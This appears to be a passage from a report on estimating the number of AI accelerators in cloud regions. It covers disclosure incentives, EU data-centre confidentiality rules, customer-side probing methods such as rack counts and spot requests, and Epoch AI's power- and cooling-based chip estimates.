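The same companies announce large quantities when it suits them. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power in twelve months. That month it also announced that Project Rainier, a computing cluster it had built for the AI developer Anthropic, contained nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips. Anthropic announced an agreement with Google for up to one million TPUs.

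These figures are hard to convert into regional chip counts. Meta's number covered the whole company, which does not run a general public cloud. Amazon's gigawatt figure was global and included power for ordinary servers. The million TPUs were an upper limit on future use. Project Rainier comes closest to a local count, but it spans several American data centres and serves one developer, so it doesn't show what other customers can rent in any region.

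Project Rainier weakens some of the arguments for secrecy. Amazon gave the number of chips, named the tenant and publicised the main site, in Indiana. It evidently thought the publicity outweighed the security risk and the benefit to competitors. The tenant had agreed, which removed one objection, and a cluster of that size attracts investors and other AI developers. But a list of all regions would also have to include the small ones, and Amazon has little to gain from telling customers in a minor region that they share a few hundred GPUs.

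In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom showed why a seller who can prove the quality of its goods may end up revealing everything. Suppose three providers have 100,000, 10,000 and 200 chips in the same country, and customers assume that any provider who says nothing has an average number. The largest provider will publish its count because it has more chips than the average. Customers then lower their guess about the other two, which gives the second provider a reason to publish too. Customers can then infer that the provider who still hasn't published is the smallest.

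This chain of disclosures has not happened with cloud regions. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gives a plausible reason. If publishing harms a company, for example by helping its competitors, the company will publish only news good enough to outweigh that harm, and the chain stops partway. This fits how companies announce their flagship sites and say nothing about most regions. The published sites are therefore unrepresentative, and anyone who treats them as typical will greatly overestimate the rest.

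Many customers may also not care how many chips a region has. Somebody who rents one eight-GPU server needs to know whether it is available today, and would behave the same way whether the region had 5,000 chips or 50,000. If few customers object when a provider withholds the count, even a small disadvantage to publishing it is enough reason not to.

### Agreements, redactions and exemptions

A cloud provider can keep its chip count private by not publishing it, unless someone else learns the count or has the right to demand it. To build a data centre, the provider has to deal with local officials, who control land and permits, and with the electric utility. They all learn things that would help an outsider estimate the count, but several legal instruments limit what they pass on.

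Local officials often sign non-disclosure agreements, promising not to reveal what a company tells them. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed one for a large data centre called Project Blue. In June 2025 the county's elected supervisors voted to sell land for the project, although nobody had publicly named the company that would use the data centre. A month later the local news site Arizona Luminaria identified the company as Amazon Web Services from a 2023 county memo. Tucson's city council rejected the project that August.

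Such an agreement probably hides few chip counts, since a county has no need to ask for them. But it stops outsiders from linking a building to a provider, which they must do before they can assign the building to a cloud region.

Utilities have more revealing information. In October 2025 the Michigan utility DTE asked state regulators to approve contracts to supply electricity to a data centre near Ann Arbor, planned for OpenAI and Oracle. The public copies had large parts blacked out, and Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected. The regulators approved the contracts in December, with conditions. The redactions hid commercial terms, but the figure most useful for estimating chip counts, the overall demand of about 1.4 gigawatts, was public all along.

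Once a government body holds a document, journalists and residents can usually request it under a public records law, but these laws have exemptions for trade secrets. The Oregonian/OregonLive, a newspaper, asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google has data centres, how much water Google used. The city refused, claiming that this was a trade secret, and when the county's district attorney ordered it to release the figures, it sued the newspaper. The city gave up in December 2022 and released the records, which showed that Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

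The Dalles case shows that an official's trade-secret claim can delay publication for more than a year even if no judge ever accepts it. Google's water bills were eventually released, and its business survived. But a chip count would reveal more to competitors than a water total, so the case doesn't prove that a dispute over chip counts would end the same way.

Federal law may be more protective. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could refuse to tell a South Dakota newspaper how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The government did not have to show that publication would substantially harm competition. A chip count given to a federal agency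 on such terms would seem to meet this standard, even if the reasons for secrecy were as weak as some of those above.

Investors can't force companies to disclose the counts either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to describe the location and general character of their main properties, but only where this is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Companies may describe their properties collectively, without details of individual buildings. Amazon's annual report gives the floor area that AWS leases and owns, but doesn't list its data centres or say how many chips it has. One region is a small part of a company as large as Amazon, so its chip count would rarely be material on its own.

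Carpinelli and colleagues note that the financial statements of the large AI companies combine costs, revenues and profits from many lines of business. They also say that the precise distribution of the American providers' data centres across countries is not publicly known. An investor can learn that a company spent tens of billions of dollars on equipment, but not how much of that went to a particular region, such as São Paulo.

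### The EU's confidentiality clause

In Europe, the companies helped write secrecy into law for energy use and other facts about buildings. The case does not cover chip counts, which the EU rules never required companies to report, but it is unusually well documented because the drafts and DIGITALEUROPE's request are available and can be compared line by line.

The EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023. Article 12 requires member states to make data centres publish information on their energy performance, except where the law protects trade secrets and confidentiality. The directive also provides for a European database that publishes only combined figures. The Commission then had to write a more detailed law, called a delegated regulation, setting out what data centres must report. It applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough to run about 400 H100s.

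The first version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), dates from December of that year. Under it, the database would publish totals for each member state and for the EU, and national governments and the Commission would have access to everything. It had no clause requiring them to keep the individual reports secret. DIGITALEUROPE proposed one in January 2024, and Microsoft sent the Commission an identical amendment, according to *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe.

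In March 2024, the European Commission adopted the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364*. The table compares it with the draft and with what DIGITALEUROPE had requested.

| | December 2023 draft | DIGITALEUROPE's request | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database publishes combined figures only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorities must keep individual reports confidential | No clause | Yes | Yes |
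| Reports count as commercially confidential when the public requests them | No clause | Yes | Yes |
| Authorities must erase the reports within two years | No clause | Yes | No clause |
| Data centres report the floor area of computer rooms | Yes | No | Yes |

The industry got the clause that mattered most for public access, though it did not get everything it wanted. Article 5(5) requires the Commission and the member states to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. It classifies this information as "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", which is almost exactly DIGITALEUROPE's wording. It also names the two EU laws that people would use to request the information, one on access to documents and one on access to environmental information. The explanation in recital 12 of the regulation also closely follows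 the industry's text.

The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, which is only partly true. The December draft limited the database to combined figures but left open whether a resident or journalist could request the report on one building. The clause rules out such requests in advance, for every data centre and every figure. An anonymous EU official said the Commission had analysed the many comments it received and "adopted a text reflecting it, as per usual practice". Microsoft said it supports greater transparency and is taking further steps towards openness "while protecting confidential business information". DIGITALEUROPE did not reply.

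Consultations exist to collect suggestions, so copying a lobbyist's wording is not in itself improper. A more serious objection is that the clause may conflict with higher law. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that binds the EU, gives the public a right to environmental information. Authorities may refuse a request to protect commercial secrets, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide "on a case-by-case basis" what deserves protection. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades.

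The objection seems strong for electricity and water use. The treaty gives special protection to public access to information on emissions, and lawyers could argue about whether that includes a data centre's electricity use. Even if it doesn't, a rule that treats every figure as a commercial secret prevents authorities from weighing the interests involved, as the treaty requires. The objection would be less useful to somebody who wanted a chip count, because the number of GPUs in a building affects the environment only through the electricity and water they use, and an authority could publish those figures directly.

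The clause also seems inconsistent with other EU rules. The directive requires data centres to publish their own figures, and under recital 6 of the regulation, operators should "make public" the required information. Yet Article 5(5) requires governments to keep the same kind of information confidential. EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association, calls the two approaches "hard to reconcile" and says that what becomes public depends on how each member state writes the directive into national law. In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to stress that they were obliged to keep the figures confidential. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German association Bitkom have since lobbied for the same confidentiality in Germany, arguing that national law should be harmonised with EU law.

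People close to the matter told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published the figures for each site. Although the figures are confidential, only 36 percent of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, which implies that nearly 1,400 had not. The Commission considers only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable. Fewer might have reported if the figures were public, so the low response doesn't refute the Commission's argument. But confidentiality has not been enough to get a complete count, and the combined figures leave out a large part of the industry.

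Even a complete, public database would not contain the number of chips. The closest figure is each data centre's installed IT power, which an analyst could use to estimate how many accelerators would fit. The Commission also planned to measure server capacity with a benchmark called SERT, but DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that SERT "does not capture the performance of accelerators", so a hall full of GPUs could score little better than one with ordinary servers.

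On May 19, 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, asking the Commission to delete what they called "Microsoft's amendment". *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers* (Pollet, 2026) describes them as a "Greens-heavy coalition". In an accompanying email, they called the clause "unlawful", according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). The Commission was revising the regulation at the time and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

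The revision adds a public label for each data centre, like the energy labels on fridges. The March 2026 draft kept everything else about individual sites confidential, according to the law firm Philip Lee. It also dropped data traffic from the reporting list, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked two years earlier, and relaxed the rules for colocation operators because of their tenants' confidentiality concerns, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026).

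The Commission had planned to present the label in early June but postponed it. Giordano and Pollet (2026), in *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism*, attribute the delay to a dispute over nuclear power, not to secrecy. A revised draft followed in July, and on September 21 the Commission published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had two months to examine it before it could take effect. The Commission expects the first labels in 2027.

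The label will make individual data centres easier to compare, but its two main grades don't measure their size. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that both grades are ratios: a data centre's total energy use and its water use, each divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A data centre that uses 11.5 gigawatt-hours a year, 10 of them for IT equipment, has an energy ratio of 1.15 and gets an A. A site with a thousand times as many chips and the same ratio would also get an A.

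## Estimating a region's size from what customers can observe

Cloud providers don't publish chip counts, so outsiders have tried to infer the size of regions from how the service behaves. Customers can see addresses, error messages, prices and how long they wait for a machine. In 2012 one researcher used such clues to count the server racks in every AWS region then open to the public. The clues that remain today are more useful for estimating how many chips are free than how many exist.

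### An upper bound from addresses

In 2011, every standard machine that AWS rented out had its own public IP address, a number that other computers use to reach it over the internet. A region therefore could not run more standard machines at once than it had addresses, and Amazon published the address ranges it might use in each region. Alestic's *Upper Limits on Number of Amazon EC2 Instances by Region* adds up the addresses in those ranges: 585,704 for Virginia, 135,156 for Ireland, 98,298 for Northern California, 43,000 for Singapore and 34,808 for Japan.

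The number of servers could easily be lower than the number of addresses, since Amazon reserves addresses well before it needs them and keeps some for network equipment. The addresses also belong to virtual machines, several of which can share one physical server. *WhoWas*, a later paper by Wang, Nappa and colleagues, showed how far such an upper bound can be from the real number. In late 2013 they repeatedly probed AWS's 4.7 million addresses, and on average only 23.7 percent answered. Some machines sat behind firewalls that ignored the probes, so the share in use was higher, but the bound may have been up to four times too high.

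### Huan Liu's rack count

In *Amazon data center*, Huan Liu (2012), a research manager at Accenture Technology Labs, described a way to count Amazon's server racks. He had launched many machines on AWS and noticed from their internal addresses, which are used only within Amazon's network, that each rack had its own block of 1,024 addresses, 768 of them for customers' machines. One machine's internal address was therefore enough to show that its rack existed.

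Liu collected these addresses in four steps:

1. List every public address that Amazon said it used.
2. Convert each one into the machine's public name, which contained the address.
3. Look up that name from a rented machine inside AWS, where the reply gave the internal address.
4. Work out which block the internal address belonged to, and count the different blocks.

SiliconANGLE's *Just How Big is the Amazon EC2 Cloud?* (2012) gives the example of a machine with the internal address 10.2.13.243. Its rack had the block from 10.2.12.0 to 10.2.15.255, so any other machine in that range was in the same rack. Liu used only Amazon's own directory and did not have to contact other customers' machines. AWS might have treated such contact as breaking its rules.

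Liu converted racks to servers by assuming that each rack held 64 blades, thin servers that slot into a shared chassis. The table's last column uses 20 servers per rack, which one of Liu's critics suggested.

| Region | Racks counted | Servers at 64 per rack (Liu) | Servers at 20 per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 5,030 | 321,920 | 100,600 |
| Ireland | 814 | 52,096 | 16,280 |
| Northern California | 630 | 40,320 | 12,600 |
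| Japan | 314 | 20,096 | 6,280 |
| Singapore | 246 | 15,744 | 4,920 |
| Oregon | 41 | 2,624 | 820 |
| São Paulo | 25 | 1,600 | 500 |
| Total | 7,100 | 454,400 | 142,000 |

Most of the error comes from the figure of 64 servers per rack. When the press reported the total, Liu added a note stressing that the number of racks was an observation but the number of servers per rack was an assumption, and that 36 servers per rack would give a total of 255,600. Miller (2012), in *Estimate*, pointed out that photos from a 2011 talk by the Amazon engineer James Hamilton showed flat "pizza box" servers and no blades. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, where benatkin (2012) had posted a link to the estimate, one commenter objected that blades are expensive to cool. Another recalled that Amazon had described racks of 20 servers and a switch, and guessed that the company had several generations of hardware.

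Miller still found the total feasible, because Hamilton had assumed that an 8-megawatt data centre could hold 46,000 servers. At that density, 454,400 servers would fill about ten such data centres and 142,000 would fill about three. This check can't show which figure is closer to the true count unless the number of data centres Amazon had is known.

The rack count missed racks on which no customer was running a machine, and it could not show whether a rack also ran other Amazon services, such as storage. It therefore best approximated the hardware offered to the public and left out whatever Amazon kept entirely for itself. It was still good enough to compare regions. Virginia had about 200 times as many racks as São Paulo, and differences in servers per rack could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Liu also repeated the count in Virginia over six months and found that Amazon was adding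 roughly 110 racks a month there.

### Why this no longer works

Amazon has since removed the pattern, apparently for security reasons. Attackers who rent a machine on the same physical server as their victim can try to spy on the victim, and a map of the racks helps them get onto that server. Xu, Wang and Wu, in *A Measurement Study on Co-residence Threat inside the Cloud*, examined the Virginia region a few years after Liu. They found that AWS had begun to reassign internal addresses dynamically and hide parts of its network. On 76 percent of the paths they traced between machines, at least one device did not identify itself.

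Private networks, which separate each customer's machines from everyone else's, damaged Liu's method more than any other change. Xu and colleagues note that only the owner of a machine in such a network can know its internal address. Wang and colleagues found that if anyone else looks up the machine's name from inside AWS, the directory returns the public address. Liu's third step therefore fails. Accounts opened after December 12, 2013 could launch machines only in private networks. By then, such networks had 13.7 percent of the public addresses in Virginia and 36.4 percent in Oregon.

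Xu and colleagues could still recognise some racks from the network paths between machines. But after renting thousands of machines in Virginia, they had identified only 109 racks, while Liu had counted 5,030 there in 2012.

Outsiders could infer little about the number of accelerators even from an exact rack count, because a rack may contain ordinary servers with no GPUs or be an NVL72 with 72 of them. A server with eight H100s needs no more network addresses than one that hosts a small shop's website. If a provider leases a whole building to one AI developer, the machines inside may never appear under a public name.

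### Lists, quotas and error messages

Customers today have several other signals. The table shows which of the four counts from the first section (installed, working, offered or free chips) each signal relates to.

| Signal | Count | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| List of chip types in a zone | Offered | Whether the number is zero |
| Quota | None | How many chips one account may rent |
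| Successful request | Offered | A minimum |
| "Insufficient capacity" error | Free | That too few chips were free for this request |
| Spot request | Free | Whether the provider has spare chips to sell cheaply |
| Spot price | Free, if any | Very little since the end of auctions |
| Waiting time | Offered and free | How demand compares with turnover |

Quotas limit how many chips a customer can use in each region, but like AWS's cap on machines per account, they don't reflect how many chips the region has. Google Cloud may raise a customer's quotas as their use grows. It lists a standard quota for the H100 but none for its newest Nvidia chips, from the H200 to the GB300, which customers must book or rent on special terms. An ordinary request for a B200 would therefore fail however many the region had.

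Error messages are more informative, at least about free chips. Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* distinguishes between a zone that doesn't offer a type of machine at all and one that temporarily has too few free. But the second error applies only to one request at one moment. Google also keeps separate pools for different ways of renting, so it may refuse a customer an ordinary machine while the same zone has spare ones on other terms. The equivalent error on AWS likewise concerns only on-demand capacity in the requested zone, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors*.

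A successful request provides firmer evidence. A customer who obtains 25 eight-GPU servers has proved that the region has at least 200 chips by any of the four counts. Proving a much larger number is expensive. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, holding 20,000 chips would cost $60,000 an hour, and the account would reach its quota long before obtaining that many.

### Probing the spare machines

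Providers rent out spare machines as "spot" machines at discounts of up to 90 percent, but can take them back at short notice. Researchers who want to use these machines for AI have measured how often they can get them, and their studies provide the best recent data on unused accelerators by region.

In *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored AWS's Oregon region for six days in March 2026. Spot machines with H100s were available only 28.64 percent of the time, and the researchers never got one with B200s. The B200 result would have been the same whether Oregon had 100 of them or 50,000, as long as AWS had none to spare for spot customers.

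The availability of spot machines depends on demand as well as on how many chips a region has. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia et al., 2026) tracked the availability of spot H100s in 13 of Google's zones, checking for up to 16 single-GPU machines in each. One zone in Delhi generally had them, while one in Oregon mostly did not. Lower demand in Delhi, where they cost four times as much as in the cheapest region, is a likelier explanation than a larger stock of H100s. Another zone, in Northern Virginia, had spot machines at night but not during the day, although the number of chips there presumably stayed the same.

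In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) probed more cheaply by requesting spot machines and canceling as soon as the provider accepted, before the machines started running and the main charges began. Between December 2024 and March 2026, they sent 336,033 requests to AWS and Azure in a series of 24-hour tests, asking for ten machines of each type every three minutes. To check the results, they also kept real machines running. The number of accepted requests matched the number of running machines in 77 percent of the AWS measurements and 89 percent of the Azure ones, and exceeded it in less than 1 percent.

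The method is fairly reliable up to ten machines, but a provider that accepts all ten requests might have ten to spare or ten thousand. In the study, when AWS or Azure took back one machine, it usually took back another of the same type in the same zone within three minutes. The researchers attribute this to each zone having a shared pool for each machine type. An estimate for a whole region would therefore have to add up many pools, each with its own limit.

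A customer might learn more by tracking individual chips. One of the Hacker News commenters was reminded of the German tank problem, in which statisticians estimate how many tanks an enemy has built from the serial numbers of a few. Nvidia's software normally shows users a unique identifier for each GPU. Suppose a customer rents 50 servers, notes the identifiers and returns the servers. A week later the customer rents 50 again and recognises five of them. If the provider assigns servers at random, the first batch made up about a tenth of the pool, so the pool contains about 500 servers. In practice, the assignment may not be random. Servers on long leases would also never turn up, so the estimate would cover only the servers that change hands, which are probably a small part of a region's AI hardware.

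### Prices, scores and waiting times

Spot prices used to be a better guide to scarcity. AWS once based them on customers' bids but no longer does, according to AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling*. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *KubePACS* that changes in pricing have since separated prices from real-time availability. Prices still vary by region, and Li and colleagues found differences of up to five times for the same type of machine. But these differences reveal little about stock, as Delhi has both a high price and plentiful supply.

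AWS and Azure now publish a placement score instead, a rating from 1 (low) to 3 (high) of a customer's chance of getting spot machines. *SpotLake* (2022) found an average score of 2.8 across all machine types on AWS, so most scores did little to distinguish one place from another. Scores for large requests are more useful. In a 24-hour test in four AWS regions, *KubePACS* requested 50 machines of various types. Types that scored high for 50 machines delivered nearly all of them, while types that scored high only for a single machine often delivered fewer than ten.

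An outsider could therefore check the score for larger and larger requests and note where it drops. This is probably the closest thing to a quantity that the providers publish, though it describes only spare machines. Google publishes even less. *Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (2026) had to exclude Google's cloud because Google does not release a history of availability.

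Waiting times depend on the size of a region, but also on two things that customers can't see. If customers have rented every server on offer, a newcomer waits roughly

$$W \approx \frac{qT}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of servers on offer, $T$ is the average rental length, and $q$ is the number of servers that customers ahead in the queue want. The invented region has 750 servers on offer. If all are taken and rentals last ten days on average, about three servers come free every hour. If customers ahead in the queue want 30 servers, a new customer waits about ten hours. The wait would be the same in a region with 75 servers if customers ahead wanted three. Only the provider knows $q$ and $T$, so a customer can't calculate $N$ from the wait.

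### Numbers in providers' research papers

Engineers at cloud companies publish research on running data centres, and their papers sometimes contain numbers that the companies would not announce. The Microsoft study that mentions "1000s" of eight-GPU machines per region is one example. Another version of it, *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025), also states that AWS offers 20,000 H100s "per region", citing a news article. That figure is AWS's advertised maximum for a single cluster, but a reader who took the paper literally would conclude that every region, even São Paulo, has 20,000 H100s.

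Cost figures in such papers can also be used to estimate chip counts. Jaiswal and colleagues simulated four language models running in three regions, using records of real requests to Microsoft's services. They found that better scheduling would cut GPU time by 25 percent and save over $2 million a month. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, $2 million pays for about 900 GPUs for a month. If those 900 are 25 percent of the total, the workload needed about 3,700 GPUs, or roughly 1,200 per region. This is far below "1000s" of eight-GPU machines, but the two figures don't conflict, because the simulation covers only one set of the services in those regions.

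The paper is more useful for interpreting the spot measurements. Microsoft can lend idle copies of its language models to outside users and reclaim them within about a minute when its own products need them. According to the paper, 25 percent of the copies in a region may be on loan at times. If providers treat whole GPU machines similarly, what spot customers see in a region partly reflects the daily rise and fall in use of the provider's own products.

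## Estimating chips from power, cooling and permits

Chips use electricity and give off heat, so outsiders can estimate how many a building holds from its power use and its cooling machinery, which is hard to hide. These estimates include chips that ordinary customers can't rent because the provider keeps them for its own products or leases them to a single AI developer.

Epoch AI has published a detailed method for making these estimates. Its database opened with 13 American sites, listed in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It had grown to 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and in December it covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its data centre model but sells the results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI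 Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### Finding a site and reading its roof

Epoch AI learns of new sites from the news, company announcements, social media and other databases. These sources sometimes name only a county. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the area for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings and recognised them as Amazon's because they looked like ones the group had already identified in Indiana. A search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio also turned up AWS and Microsoft sites.

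From above, a data centre can look much like a warehouse, so the researchers look for three kinds of equipment around it:

- **Cooling units** stand beside the building or on its roof and have fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are plain boxes in a neat row along a wall.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a grey slab with metal frames and cables. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

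A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, the Federation of American Scientists advises.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. The number and size of the fans help to identify the type of cooling. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many small fans; each unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24. A cooling tower, which removes heat by evaporating water, has a few very large ones.

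### Permits and company documents

A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and many American local authorities publish these permits online. The permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site in a blackout, so the generators' combined power is a rough guide to the site's peak demand.

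Estimating a site's power capacity from its backup generators can produce a figure that is too high or too low. For a set of Amazon data centres planned in Ohio around 2015, the filings listed 18 generators of 2.5 megawatts per building, or 45 megawatts. Data Center Frontier's *Regional Data Center Clusters Power Amazon’s Cloud* estimated the capacity at only about 32 megawatts, presumably because some generators would be spares. Epoch AI warns that generators can instead understate demand at the largest AI sites, where backup power is increasingly often far below peak demand.

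Utilities are another source. In Memphis, the local utility published a satellite image of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, and marked an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. A later image showed another substation about as large as the planned one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that this third substation could also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the extra power xAI had requested.

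Colossus also shows that permits alone can be an unreliable guide. According to the same study, aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, when xAI was being offered permits for 15.

Companies occasionally publish the figures an analyst needs. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, gave the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report. Press releases are less dependable. Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the eastern end still looked unfinished in August.

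### From heat to power, and from power to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat a building can get rid of limits the amount of computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI estimates the IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, as follows:

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n_c \, C}{k}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of cooling units and $C$ is the heat each can remove. Epoch's researchers estimate $C$ from visible features such as the number and diameter of the fans, using a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The divisor $k$, the "cooling overhead", is a little above 1 because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

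Permits and utilities often give the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch assumes by default that a facility's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if a hyperscaler such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. A 100-megawatt facility would then have 83 or 71 megawatts of IT power, so an analyst who mistakes facility power for IT power can overcount the chips by 20 to 40 percent.

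The number of chips follows from the IT power:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p \times s \times 1.14}$$

Here $p$ is the chip's maximum power, which manufacturers usually publish. The server overhead $s$ is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its accelerators. It is above 1 because a server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The factor 1.14 is the IT overhead, which covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72.

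For Nvidia chips, Epoch calculates $s$ from data sheets. For other makers' servers, it replaces both overheads with a single factor of 1.74, which also comes from the GB200 NVL72. An H100 server has a higher combined overhead of about 2.1. If the overhead of Google's TPU servers is more like that of H100 servers, Epoch's method would overcount TPUs by about a fifth.

The analyst must also decide which type of chip is in the building, which satellite images cannot show. Epoch usually infers the type from the building's owner and opening date, assuming that chips start work about three months after they are sold. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s, and that a Google building running in early 2026 uses a mix of two TPU generations. This reasoning could be circular, because some of Epoch's figures on who owns which chips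 come from its own studies of data centres. Epoch says it infers chip types using only the ownership data that is independent of those studies.

### What 100 megawatts could hold

Suppose a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and the analyst believes it is full of H100s. Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight H100s gives a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. The H100 alone draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, so the server overhead is 1.82. Multiplying by the IT overhead brings the power per chip to 1.45 kilowatts:

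$$N = \frac{100{,}000\ \text{kW}}{0.7 \times 1.82 \times 1.14\ \text{kW}} \approx 69{,}000$$

SemiAnalysis' estimate of 1.37 kilowatts per H100, cited in the first section, is lower even though it includes cooling. This is probably because servers seldom draw the maximum power listed on their data sheets. An operator who plans for typical use could fit more chips into the same 100 megawatts.

Now suppose the building contains B300s, the Blackwell Ultra chips that AWS brought to São Paulo in 2026. Nvidia's guide to its eight-chip B300 server lists its power consumption as 14.5 kilowatts and its 8-bit speed as 72 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second). That speed assumes sparsity, which doubles the advertised figure, so each chip's dense speed is 4.5 petaflops, or 2.27 H100e. The table also includes Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, whose eight-chip server uses about 24 kilowatts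 and reaches 140 petaflops, according to Nvidia.

| | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1.28 kW | 1.81 kW | 3.0 kW |
| With IT overhead | 1.45 kW | 2.07 kW | 3.42 kW |
| Chips in 100 MW | 69,000 | 48,000 | 29,000 |
| H100e per chip | 1.0 | 2.27 | 8.8 |
| H100e in 100 MW | 69,000 | 110,000 | 259,000 |
| H100e if the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 | 49,000–96,000 | 79,000–154,000 | 185,000–362,000 |

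The Rubin column assumes that Nvidia's figure of 140 petaflops is dense, as it appears to be. If the figure includes sparsity, the building would have about 129,000 H100e.

Assuming B300s instead of H100s lowers the estimated number of chips by 30 percent and raises the estimated computing power by 60 percent. The last row applies Epoch's margin of error, which is that 80 percent of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An analyst who knows neither the exact power nor which of the two chips is installed gets a range of 49,000 to 154,000 H100e, and that range doesn't account for the one in five power estimates that should be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

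The choice of chip matters just as much for real buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska campus with three working buildings and two more expected in 2028, each with 79 megawatts of IT power. It estimates computing power at 40,000 H100e for the building that opened in April 2024, 48,000 for the one that opened that November, and 111,000 for the one from 2026. It projects 304,000 and 401,000 for the two future buildings. The tenfold spread comes from assumptions about which TPUs Google will install in which year. An owner can also replace old chips with new ones without changing the outside of the building, and an estimate based on the opening date would then be far too low.

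### How accurate the estimates are

Omaha also provides the clearest check of the cooling model. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permitted flow is equivalent to 211.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent above the model's figure.

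This confirms that the researchers can estimate a cooling tower's capacity, but not that they know how much equipment it cools. Epoch estimates 79 megawatts of IT power for each Omaha building, well under half of the 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. Google may have installed far more cooling than the computers need, to allow for repairs or the hottest days. Using 210.5 megawatts directly in the chip formula would give more than twice Epoch's count.

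Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and it calls its estimates for both near-perfect. In other cases it compared the model's results with a reference value, such as the power implied by a known number of chips, and the results were 77 to 118 percent of these values. That range probably understates the model's error, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the reference data after finding larger errors at first. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide for a new site. In theory the error could be larger still, since a unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the prediction under its product specifications, depending on how the operator runs it.

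Estimates are better when they draw on several independent sources. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of the total power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. The highest is 37 percent above the lowest, a modest difference given how different the underlying evidence is.

Epoch's cooling-based estimate for Colossus was less precise. The Federation of American Scientists gives the range as roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published expectation of 300. Colossus reportedly has 200,000 GPUs. If all of them were H100s, the chip formula would give 291 megawatts of IT power, so here the reported chip count gives a more precise estimate than the cooling equipment does.

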